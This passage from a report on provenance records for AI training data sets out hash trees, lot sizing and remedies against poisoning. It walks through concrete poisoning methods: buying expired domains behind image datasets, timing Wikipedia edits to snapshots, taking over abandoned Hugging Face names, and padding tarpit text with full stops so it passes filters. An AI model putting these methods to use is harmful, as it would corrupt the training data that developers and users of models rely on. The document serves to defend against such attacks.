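The food rule requires a firm that transforms food to record how much it used from each lot. For data, the same entry allows an exact mass balance. Suppose a filter that only deletes documents receives 100,000 and lists 40,000 as removed. It should pass on 60,000. If it passes on 60,250, then 250 documents have no original, and somebody should find out where they came from. This check is far more sensitive than adding up bushels of grain, because a computer can match every document that comes out to one that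 went in.

Mixing is also easier to deal with in training data than in food. Nobody can separate flour from a hundred farms, and US law makes some allowance for this. The eCFR's *Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022), the federal regulation, exempts most raw commodities, other than fresh produce, that firms combine from different companies' farms before processing. Registered firms that handle the mixture need to keep only one-step records. But a document stays separate after a developer shuffles it in with a billion others, so the developer can remove it at any time before training if it still has its original lot code.

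Training blends the lots together, and nobody can read them back out of the model's parameters, so the entry for this step has to connect the lots to the finished model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record of the datasets and their hashes, the rules for sampling from them, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, and the start and end times. The signature also covers a hash of the model, so someone who downloads the model can check that the record belongs to that exact file.

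### Connecting a record to its text

A lot code is only a name, and somebody could attach it to different text by mistake or on purpose. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) was an early proposal to prevent this with cryptography. It covered the training data, the software, the finished model and the data used to test the model.

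A developer could compute a single hash for a whole lot. That would reveal any change, but not which document had changed, and a person with only one document couldn't check whether it belonged to the lot. A hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) solves both problems. Take a lot of four documents, $D_1$ to $D_4$, and a hash function $H$. The developer first hashes each document:

$h_1 = H(D_1), \quad h_2 = H(D_2), \quad h_3 = H(D_3), \quad h_4 = H(D_4)$

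The next step is to join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and then do the same with the two results:

$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \quad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$

The symbol $\|$ means "joined end to end", and $R$ is called the root. If somebody adds a sentence to $D_3$, then $h_3$ changes, which changes $h_{34}$ and so $R$. A developer who has both versions of the tree can find the change by working down from the root. Since $h_{12}$ is the same in both, the change must be in $D_3$ or $D_4$, and comparing the old and new values of $h_3$ and $h_4$ shows which.

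The tree also gives a short proof of membership. To show that $D_3$ belonged to the lot, its owner supplies $D_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. Anyone who has the published root can compute $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and then $R$, and check whether $R$ matches the published root, without seeing the other three documents. The proof takes about $\log_2 N$ hashes for $N$ documents, which is 17 for a lot of 100,000 and 28 for a collection of 260 million.

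*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) points out that a firm can publish the root without revealing the documents, and that doing so commits the firm to that exact dataset. A data vendor could therefore let customers check its deliveries without revealing the text to competitors.

The hash has to cover everything the model will learn from. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) relabelled some recordings of trucks as cars to attack a program that identifies vehicles by sound. The attack worked with fewer than 0.5% of the labels corrupted. The recordings hadn't changed, so hashes of the audio alone would still have matched. Dahme therefore proposes a hash tree that covers each recording's identifier and label as well as its audio, with the training program checking the tree's root before it loads anything.

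### Rewritten and merged documents

Developers deliberately change most documents before training on them, and even removing a menu from a web page produces a hash unrelated to the original's. So each new document needs a link to its parents, the documents it came from.

Suppose a program strips the advertising from $D_3$ to make $D_5$, and a language model then writes a summary, $D_6$, of $D_2$ and $D_5$. The record for $D_5$ would contain the hashes of $D_5$ and $D_3$, and the name and version of the program. The record for $D_6$ would contain the hashes of $D_6$, $D_2$ and $D_5$, and the model and prompt that produced the summary. If $D_3$ later turns out to contain poison, the developer can follow the links forward to $D_5$ and $D_6$, even if the summary shares no sentences with $D_3$. The summary may have left out the poisoned passage, in which case the developer discards a harmless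 document, but this is usually a small loss.

Without such links, researchers have to work out a dataset's sources from its text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, did this for datasets used in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems with answers a program can check. They read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset so they could strip out added instructions, then used hashes to find exact matches. For the remaining problems, a program searched for others with a similar meaning, and people judged each candidate match. When too many problems were still unmatched, the team looked for datasets it might have missed and started again.

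They traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources. This is impressive, but the material probably helped. A maths problem is still recognisable after someone rewords it or removes the multiple-choice answers, whereas a forum post that a model has summarised together with five others may not be. Recording a parent link would have added a few dozen bytes per problem to the datasets.

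### Fingerprints of whole datasets

Sometimes a firm wants to know whether two datasets overlap but can't get hold of both. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a tool from a security company, produces a compact fingerprint for this purpose. It uses a method called MinHash. Datasig hashes every item in a dataset, then scrambles the list of hashes in 400 different ways and keeps the smallest value each time. Two datasets get the same smallest value with a probability equal to their similarity:

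$J = \dfrac{\text{number of items in both datasets}}{\text{number of items in either dataset}}$

The share of the 400 values that match is therefore an estimate of $J$. Trail of Bits puts the margin of error at about 5%. In its test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comparing the full training set with half of it gave an estimate of 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%.

A fingerprint like this could reveal that a supposedly new dataset is mostly an old one under another name. If the old one was poisoned, that would be a good reason to examine the new one more closely. But the fingerprint can't show that two datasets are identical, and it is poor at detecting small additions. If an attacker adds 250 documents to a lot of 100,000, $J$ is still 0.9975, and there is a 37% chance that all 400 values stay the same. If the attacker adds 250 documents to 260 million, the chance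 that any value changes is about 1 in 2,600. A developer who needs to detect such a change should compare roots instead.

Datasig also counts only identical items as shared, so changing one character in every document would leave no measurable overlap with the original dataset. Developers can find near-copies by applying MinHash to the phrases within each document, as many duplicate-removal programs do, but they need the text for that. A fingerprint also doesn't prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset, since whoever published it could have computed it from other data. Trail of Bits describes the software as a proof of concept.

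### How large should a lot be?

The following example is this report's own calculation. A corpus of 260 billion tokens, the size of the largest dataset in the 250-document experiments, would contain 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A 64-byte record for each document could hold a 32-byte hash, a lot number, a date and a pointer to fuller details stored elsewhere. Together the records would take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, while the text itself would take up around a terabyte.

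Now divide the corpus into $L$ equal lots and scatter $k$ poisoned documents through it at random. Each poisoned document has a chance of $1 - 1/L$ of missing any particular lot, so the expected number of lots with at least one poisoned document is:

$E = L\left(1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{1}{L}\right)^{k}\right)$

With 100,000 documents per lot, the corpus has 2,600 lots, and 250 poisoned documents would fall in about 238 of them. Withdrawing those lots would remove nearly 24 million documents, or 9% of the corpus, to get rid of the 250 poisoned ones.

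| Documents per lot | Number of lots | Lots touched by 250 scattered documents | Share of corpus withdrawn | Share withdrawn if all 250 are in one lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 260 | 161 | 62% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 2,600 | 238 | 9% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 26,000 | 249 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 260,000 | 250 | 0.1% | 0.0004% |

The last column shows the loss when lots are grouped by who controls the source and one party planted all the poisoned documents on one site. Only one lot is affected, whatever its size. At 100,000 documents per lot, this grouping reduces the loss by a factor of 238 without adding any records. An attacker who posts on 250 separate sites removes this advantage, and then only small lots help. If each lot held 65 documents, the average for a domain in the August crawl, withdrawing 250 lots would remove only about 16,000 documents.

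These figures assume that the lots are equal in size and that the developer has already found every poisoned document. Real sites vary greatly in size, and an attacker would probably prefer the big ones.

Lots can be small without their records taking up much storage. Even four million lots with a kilobyte of description each would add only 4 gigabytes. Labelling also takes little extra work, because a program can do it as it processes the documents.

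The better argument for large lots is that there are fewer of them to examine. The method that Baracaldo and colleagues tested retrains the model once for each group, leaving that group out. This was practical for small classifiers but would be far too expensive for 2,600 lots and a large language model. They also found that judging many items from one source together makes the effect of poison easier to see. It therefore seems best to keep records for small lots and combine them by site or vendor for testing, since a developer can't split a large lot if nobody recorded what was in it.

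### When datasets are copied and cut up

One-step records work fairly well when a few firms sell to each other under contract. They work less well for public datasets, because someone might download one, keep the tenth that looks useful, combine it with parts of two others and upload the result under a new name. *OpenDataArena* (2025) found evidence of this borrowing scattered across papers, repositories and blogs, rarely in a standard form.

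In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents to read this documentation and work out which datasets were built from which others. Starting from 83 popular datasets used after pretraining, the system found 430 datasets connected by 971 links. In open-instruct-v1, 46% of the examples were redundant because its makers had included the same material through more than one source. The same process could duplicate a poisoned example.

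A second case shows what one-step records would miss. Omni-Math is a collection of olympiad problems for testing models, so it shouldn't be in their training data. But two training datasets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, included many of its problems. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, drew on those two and ended up with 38% of Omni-Math, although its makers had never added it themselves. They could have recorded both immediate sources accurately and still not known the test problems were there, and poisoned data could spread unnoticed in the same way.

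Tracing forward is just as awkward. Suppose a developer discovers that lot A-17 in a large public dataset is poisoned. Under one-step records, the publisher could at best warn everyone who had downloaded the dataset. Someone with only a tenth of it wouldn't know whether they had any of A-17, and someone who got the data from a copy on another site would never receive the warning. Tracing back would depend on each person along the way still being available to answer.

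Keeping each document's original lot code in every copy and subset would fix most of this. The developer could then publish the code for A-17, and anyone could search their own data for it. Caco's makers could have searched for Omni-Math's code too. Food gets a new code when a firm transforms it, but a transformed document can keep its parents' codes alongside its own.

The root of a lot's hash tree would make a good lot code, because two different lots would in practice never have the same root. The owner of a single document could also use the root to show that the document came unchanged from the lot, even if it had been passed along several times. For a lot of 100,000 documents, the proof would take 17 hashes, or about half a kilobyte.

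Vendors may not want customers to know where they get their data. Under the food rule, instead of naming the place that assigned a lot's code, a firm can supply a web address where only the FDA can see the details. A data vendor could do the same for an investigator or a regulator.

Codes survive only if people keep them, and few of the developers in the licence audits kept even a copyright notice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't recover a source that a dataset's makers chose to hide, and nobody could search for a code that someone had deleted. A false code is easier to catch, provided the document is supposed to be unchanged, because the document's hash won't fit the tree. If the document is supposed to be a rewritten version, the tree can confirm only that the original existed. Somebody would still have to compare the two texts, or rerun the rewriting program, to find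 out whether one came from the other.

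## Would records stop data from being changed after it was checked?

A hash tree lets a developer confirm that a document is the one its publisher recorded. This stops an attacker only if the publisher computes the hashes before the attacker reaches the data and the developer compares them before training. Publishers and users of large datasets have often skipped one or both of these steps. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two attacks that exploit these omissions.

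In split-view poisoning, the dataset is a list of web addresses, and an attacker takes over some of the addresses after the publisher has looked at them. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before somebody copies it, so the copy keeps the edit even though moderators soon remove it from the site. Two security researchers demonstrated another route in 2025 by taking over abandoned account names on a site that hosts AI models.

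All of these resemble the fraud that Chris Elliott feared in cold stores, where somebody could relabel meat after the inspectors had left.

### Datasets made of web addresses

Large image datasets often contain no images, only rows that each give a picture's web address and a caption. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset runs a program that downloads whatever it finds at those addresses. Publishers work this way because pictures take up a lot of space (several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, one of the largest datasets) and because republishing them could breach copyright or privacy. LAION, the non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, describes its datasets in *Questions, answered* as "simply indexes to the internet". It discarded its own copies of the photos after analysing them.

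The publisher and the user therefore visit each address at different times, sometimes years apart. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, an attacker can lease the name and put a different picture at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is in the published list. A lot record that gave the address, the caption and the date of collection would still be accurate, but the user would receive the attacker's picture.

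Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 of its 408 million pictures, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the pictures were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it and some of the first domains had already expired.

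To test whether this was enough to do harm, the team trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen pictures, they replaced 1,000 pictures in the dataset (0.00025% of the total) to make the model mislabel the chosen picture. This worked for six of the ten. They also tried to make a safety filter treat ten innocent pictures as obscene, and succeeded with nine. These are small samples from a single trained model, but the attacks needed only a fortieth of the pictures that $60 would buy. However, the attacker can't choose the captions, so some targets would cost more than others.

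This kind of attack harms only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived from August 2022. Their server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false picture. Most visitors were ordinary web crawlers. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. For Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, these criteria cut the number of internet addresses from 2,401 to 64. Even with these criteria, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

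The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and were now showing different pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, and its new owner was using it to display advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they searched it less thoroughly. The original files no longer existed, so they had to compare numerical summaries of the pictures. This comparison flagged 183 million altered pictures on 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these pictures, so they could have missed a small attack.

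### What exact matching costs

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of each picture next to its address. The user's download program computes the hash of each picture it receives and discards the picture if its hash differs from the published one. Provided the publisher computed the hash before the attack, an attacker who takes over a domain can remove pictures from the dataset but can't replace them.

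A hash can show that a file is bit-for-bit the same as the one that was checked. The comparison takes almost no computation, and the user doesn't have to trust the website or its owner. Food inspectors have no equivalent. The DNA tests that exposed horsemeat in beef products could identify the species, but no test could show that a frozen block was the same one an inspector had approved a month earlier.

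Exact hash matching also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the pictures again. Of the original 3.3 million, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched the old hashes. Websites routinely resize pictures, crop them or save them in another format, and any of these changes the hash. A user who insisted on a match would have kept a third of the original dataset. LAION-400M's publishers made their hashes optional for this reason. Carlini's team wrote that many people care more about a model's accuracy than its security.

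A perceptual hash tolerates more change because it summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets the same code or a similar one. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes would mostly protect users from accidental changes.

Structured data allows a better compromise. Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, studied files in JSON, a common format for tables and records. A program that reads such a file and saves it again may turn 34 into 34.0, which changes the hash but not the number. Their method converts the file to a standard form before hashing it. Reordering named fields or writing the same number differently then leaves the hash unchanged, but changing 34 to 43 or turning a number into text still changes it.

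The researchers tested the new method with six AI models acting as agents, each of which had to decide whether to accept a file forwarded by another agent. The agents accepted harmless conversions in 28.5% of trials with an ordinary checksum and 98.8% with the new method. They also correctly rejected altered files slightly more often with the new method (97.4% of trials, up from 93.8%). The test used 36 files and changes that the researchers selected, so real data may be messier.

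Gao and Clark's method is safe because its rules define exactly which differences don't matter. It's hard to write equally strict rules for pictures, since resizing a picture changes nearly all of its data. Even for text, a difference that the hash ignores could in principle serve as a trigger, because a language model reads 34 and 34.0 as different tokens. A developer who checks the standard form should therefore also train on it.

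Another solution is to distribute the data itself, as Common Crawl does with its saved pages. Split-view poisoning is therefore mainly a threat to models trained on images, and to developers who re-download web pages that someone else selected.

### Do publishers and users check?

Hashes help only if the download program checks them. Of the ten datasets Carlini and colleagues studied, only two, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, supplied cryptographic hashes of their pictures at the time. Neither had an official download program. The team looked at the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset and found only one that could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run a separate program to do it.

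The paper's reviewers objected that split-view and frontrunning poisoning worked only where standard protection was missing, so the work hadn't exposed a flaw in any established defence. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that publishers had released three more without hashes after the paper first appeared. Both points are fair. The problem wasn't technically difficult, so it is easier to solve, but it is also harder to explain why so few people had solved it.

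After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added SHA-256 cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but because the check is optional, it protects only the people who use it.

Some newer lists also include hashes. DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pictures and captions, supplies an image hash with each address, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), although users must still download the pictures from the web. Re-LAION-5B pairs each address with a hash of the image file, as heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports. LAION published this revised list of 5.5 billion pictures after researchers found links to child abuse images in the original. It is unclear how many users compare the hashes.

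Hashes that a publisher adds later can also match poisoned data. Nobody kept the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes probably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced a picture by then, the hash would match the attacker's version, and a user who checked the hash would reject the original.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Volunteer moderators usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. But developers who want Wikipedia's text normally download snapshots of the site, because its rules forbid crawling. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, publishes these snapshots regularly. If a bad edit is live when the program making the snapshot copies that article, it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site two minutes later.

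In 2022 an attacker could have predicted fairly well when a Wikipedia article would be copied into the snapshot, because the program making it worked through the articles in a fixed order, at a steady pace and on a public schedule. The attacker would need to edit the article shortly before it was copied, so that volunteers had little time to remove the edit. Carlini and colleagues studied this without vandalising Wikipedia. They used 18 months of its edit history to measure how long volunteers took to undo edits, and found that about a third of the reversals took more than an hour. Combining this with the error in their timing predictions, they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles.

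Wikipedias in other languages were often more exposed. The team repeated the calculation for 35 of them, and the results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

No attacker would reach 6.5% in practice, because that would require making a bad edit to every English Wikipedia article in about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans those who misbehave. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few articles could keep trying.

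Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the Olmo 3 models. Even if 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents were poisoned, they would make up only about 0.004% of the collection. But this offers little protection against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. An attacker would need far less than 1% of English Wikipedia to supply the 250 documents used in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

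A hash can't stop this attack, because the poison is already in the snapshot when the Foundation computes the hash. The closest parallel in food is a batch that leaves the factory before the laboratory finds that it is bad, even though it may match its paperwork. Predictable inspections are a problem in both cases. A cold store can hide its bad goods if it knows when the inspector is coming, and the poisoner can use a known schedule to show bad data only while the program is copying.

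### Random order and a day's wait

One remedy is for the Foundation to copy the articles in random order. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, which was the figure for English Wikipedia. An attacker who can't tell when the program will reach an article has to hope that it arrives during those 2.5 hours. The share of articles protected is then:

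$1 - \dfrac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.9$

Carlini and colleagues put the figure at 89.5%. This requires almost no resources, but the figure assumes that the attacker gives up after the first reversal. An attacker with many new accounts could restore the edit each time a volunteer removed it, and would have a better chance of succeeding.

The more thorough remedy is a holding period. The Foundation would take its snapshot, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime before releasing it. It would accept corrections only from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use that day to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters to a developer who will train on it for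 months.

These percentages count only edits that somebody eventually undid. They leave out edits that nobody noticed, which an attacker would presumably aim for, in quiet articles or in languages with few moderators. Edits can also influence models without breaking any rule. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined changes that a group of animal-welfare volunteers had made to Wikipedia. The changes were factual, followed Wikipedia's policies and survived normal review, yet they affected the language models trained on them. This was not poisoning, but it shows that a holding period removes only what moderators consider bad.

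A holding period also depends on moderators to correct errors. Most sites in Common Crawl have no equivalent of Wikipedia's volunteers, and nobody knows how long to wait for an error on an abandoned blog to be corrected.

Wikimedia has changed its snapshots since the study, though apparently for other reasons. English Wikipedia used to have snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. According to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), a task on the Foundation's public planning site, Wikimedia dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export system alongside the old ones. The new system uses an internal table of current page versions, reportedly updated daily, so the timing measurements from 2022 may no longer hold for its files. But the old system still produces the file containing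 the article text. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer snapshots to target, but the plan includes neither random order nor a holding period.

The new files come with a list of SHA-256 hashes, which the Foundation adopted in place of two older and weaker methods (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). A developer can use the list to check whether a file has changed since the export.

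Developers can create their own holding period without waiting for the Foundation to add one. If the lot record for each article includes the revision number that the snapshot captured, a developer can check the article's public history a week later and drop any revision that volunteers have since undone. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, makes this easier by selling a live stream of every change. It also lets customers take snapshots on their own schedule, which an outsider would find much harder to predict.

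### When a name changes hands

Developers increasingly get both models and datasets from Hugging Face, where each item is identified by its owner's name and its title. If the owner deletes its account, a stranger can register the same owner name and upload something else under the same full name. A program that downloads the item by name will then get the stranger's version. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how far such a substitution could spread.

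Researchers searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which companies run AI models, and found several models whose owners' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. On each service, they took over one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, the code gave them access to the machine running it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could claim.

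Users would sometimes get a warning that a stranger could take over an account name. If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail until a stranger registers the name, and somebody may ask why. But if the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, for example after a merger, Hugging Face forwards requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads continue. Once a stranger registers the old name, the forwarding stops and users begin to receive the stranger's files with no interruption.

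Google had marked the models in its catalogue with a green tick to show it had verified that they would run on its service. The tick stayed after a model's owner had gone, and it was not a reliable guide to what the model contained. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocking them. This closes most of the gap, but a stranger who claimed an abandoned name before the next scan might still avoid the block. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, and they considered the underlying problem unsolved when they published in September.

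The demonstration involved models and was meant to break into machines, not to poison training data. But Hugging Face names datasets the same way it names models, so a training program that requests a dataset by name alone probably has the same weakness. A poisoner could easily exploit it by copying the original dataset and adding a few hundred examples. The number of rows would hardly change, and most users would have no reason to check the data.

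Developers can guard against altered data by requesting a dataset by its contents as well as its name. Hugging Face stores each version of a model or dataset under a hash, a code computed from the files, and a developer can include that hash in the program that downloads them. The download then fails if a stranger has replaced the files. Some publishers also make the hash the main way to find the data. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for training software to spot dog droppings, is available from networks that look files up by their hash, so changing a single bit gives the dataset a different address.

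Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a copy on storage that the developer controls, which works even if the original disappears. Either method ties the developer to one version, which keeps out harmful changes but also helpful ones, such as a new release from which the publisher has removed poisoned data. The developer therefore needs another way to learn about such removals.

### Who keeps the list of hashes?

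All of these checks depend on a list of hashes that the attacker can't alter. If the list is stored next to the data, someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace both, and the hashes will still match. Gao and Clark likewise say that the hash for a forwarded file has to come from the owner's own record, not from whoever passed on the copy.

A dishonest publisher, or an intruder in its systems, could also send a poisoned version to one customer and a clean version to everyone else. Each customer's hashes would match the version it received. Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing a solution from web security, where the organisations that vouch for websites enter each certificate they issue in a public log. A dataset's publisher could likewise log its list of addresses, captions and hashes, or just the root of its hash tree. Two customers could then check whether they had received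 the same dataset, and a publisher that wanted to deceive one of them would have to enter the poisoned version in the public log.

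## Would records stop data that was poisoned at its source?

A public log can show that every customer received the same dataset, but not whether somebody poisoned the text before the publisher logged it. An attacker could do this by publishing pages for crawlers to collect, by working as an annotator or selling data, or by tampering with a model that generates training text. Campaigners have openly tried the first method on the web, but the evidence for the other two comes almost entirely from experiments.

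Accurate records still let developers screen data before training. They could accept data only from known sources, limit how much they take from each one, or hold back new sources until someone has reviewed them, but each of these rules would also keep out some text that hasn't been poisoned.

### Pages written for crawlers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had counted about 150 sites, which copied their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites investigators who counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that its main target was apparently AI training data rather than human readers.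 A lot record for one of these articles could give the correct site and date.

Researchers disagree about whether the campaign works. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the network's false claims and reported that a third of the answers repeated them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones, and hadn't separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that warned against it. In their own test, they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

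Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such a gap a data void and think it explains the citations better than a successful attack does. Their test was small, and they ran it on a single day in April 2025.

The chatbots in that test could also search the web, so a citation doesn't show that the page was in the training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters and described it on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating the story within 24 hours. Nobody trains a leading model that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching, and records of training data would not help against that.

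There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matching passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%), and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, further on such articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

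Most of this material presumably exists to persuade people, and its publishers may not have had AI in mind. But a government that wanted to influence models could do so by publishing more of it under its own name.

### Poison that passes the filters

The organisers of Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, say they want to damage AI. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that they ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically unlimited supply of bad data, much of it computer code with logical errors. The organisers are anonymous and reportedly work for large American AI companies.

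*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found made-up facts, misused programming functions or faulty logic in 66.5% of the code samples from the service. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the published filters for StarCoder2, an open coding model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters mainly check whether a file looks like normal code and don't test whether the code is correct.

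The same team studied tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Filters kept only 16.4% of one tarpit's output, but 91.9% after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. A common rule discards lines without closing punctuation because menus and buttons usually lack it, and anyone who knows the rule can satisfy it by adding full stops.

Some of this output has reached real datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and one page in FineWeb from a tarpit called Nepenthes. They traced the text only as far as the datasets, and there is little reason to expect that it has harmed a model yet. Halder and colleagues found that the general damage done by faulty code with no common trigger depends on the poisoned share of the data. Few people seem to be taking part,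 since only 4.6% of the actions against AI that the researchers identified in Reddit communities that argue about AI involved data poisoning.

The makers of open models publish their filters, so an attacker can run them instead of guessing what they measure. Graf and colleagues assumed that an attacker would do this. In their simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters for the Olmo 3 data, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. They don't consider the difference significant. Developers could keep their filters secret, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

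The dairies could have tested for melamine once they knew about it, but with some poisoned code it isn't clear what a tester should look for. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes how code owners can poison their code so that it still works but nobody gains by training on it without permission. CodeQL, a program that searches code for faults, did not separate the poisoned samples from clean ones. A detector trained for the task flagged too much clean code to be useful, even though half of its examples were poisoned. Automatically reformatting the code didn't remove the poison's effect.

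### Known sources only

If filters can't recognise poisoned text, a developer might reject it by source. Bergmanis and colleagues did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. They removed pages from blacklisted domains, including the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites. They still found a good deal of propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the documents.

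The team argues that the filtering was justified because Russian law punishes people for expressing the opposite views, so the surviving text is one-sided. It concedes that the model may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. Nobody has yet formally tested how much the filtering changed the model's answers.

A list of bad sources also misses many bad pages. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained coders judged whether each page supported a particular Russian propaganda narrative, and 388 did. A blocklist compiled from four public lists caught only 35% of these, and most of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. A strong language model that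 read the pages found 69% of the supporting ones, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support the narrative.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for someone who is looking for poison. One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia. A journalist can believe that without taking part in a campaign. But the example shows why a website's reputation is a poor guide to any one page on it.

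An allow-list, which admits only approved sources, is stricter. It would exclude the Pravda sites and most newly created domains, but not comments that an attacker had posted on approved sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they examined. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they planted in simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting documents survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a page picked at random:

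$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250 documents. An attacker who posted only on pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, assuming that the site accepted and kept each comment and that the crawler came back for it. A developer can prevent this by discarding all comments, but that would also remove most of the answers on any site where people help each other in the comments.

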